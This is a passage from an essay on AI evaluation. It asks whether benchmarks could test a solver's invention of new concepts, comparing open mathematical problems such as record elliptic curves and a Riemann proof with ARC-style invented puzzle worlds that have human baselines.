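Testing whether the solver had to produce a concept it did not start with would bring the two sides much closer, because supporters of hard problems want those problems to require new concepts too. Neither changing the rules nor sheer difficulty would then be the aim. The record elliptic curves would fail such a test, since they came from a known technique. The Riemann proof would probably pass if Alpöge's account of the theta lifts holds up.

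In practice, it is hard to know whether an idea is new. A tester who writes a puzzle has a solution in mind, so the idea can be new only to the solver, and it may have been in a model's training data. With an open problem, nobody has the complete solution beforehand, but there is no human score to compare with, and the problem cannot be reused as a test once someone solves it. It may also turn out, as with the curves, to need no new idea.

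A test in the ARC tradition could avoid some of these problems by using small invented worlds. The domino puzzle becomes easy once the solver thinks of counting colours, and a tester could design games that are practical to finish only if the player invents a similar quantity that isn't shown on the screen. People could play the same games to provide a baseline. But a puzzle that an ordinary person can solve in an afternoon requires a smaller invention than a problem that mathematicians failed to solve for 167 years. A system might make the smaller kind of invention long before it could make the larger kind without someone like Alpöge to choose the direction.
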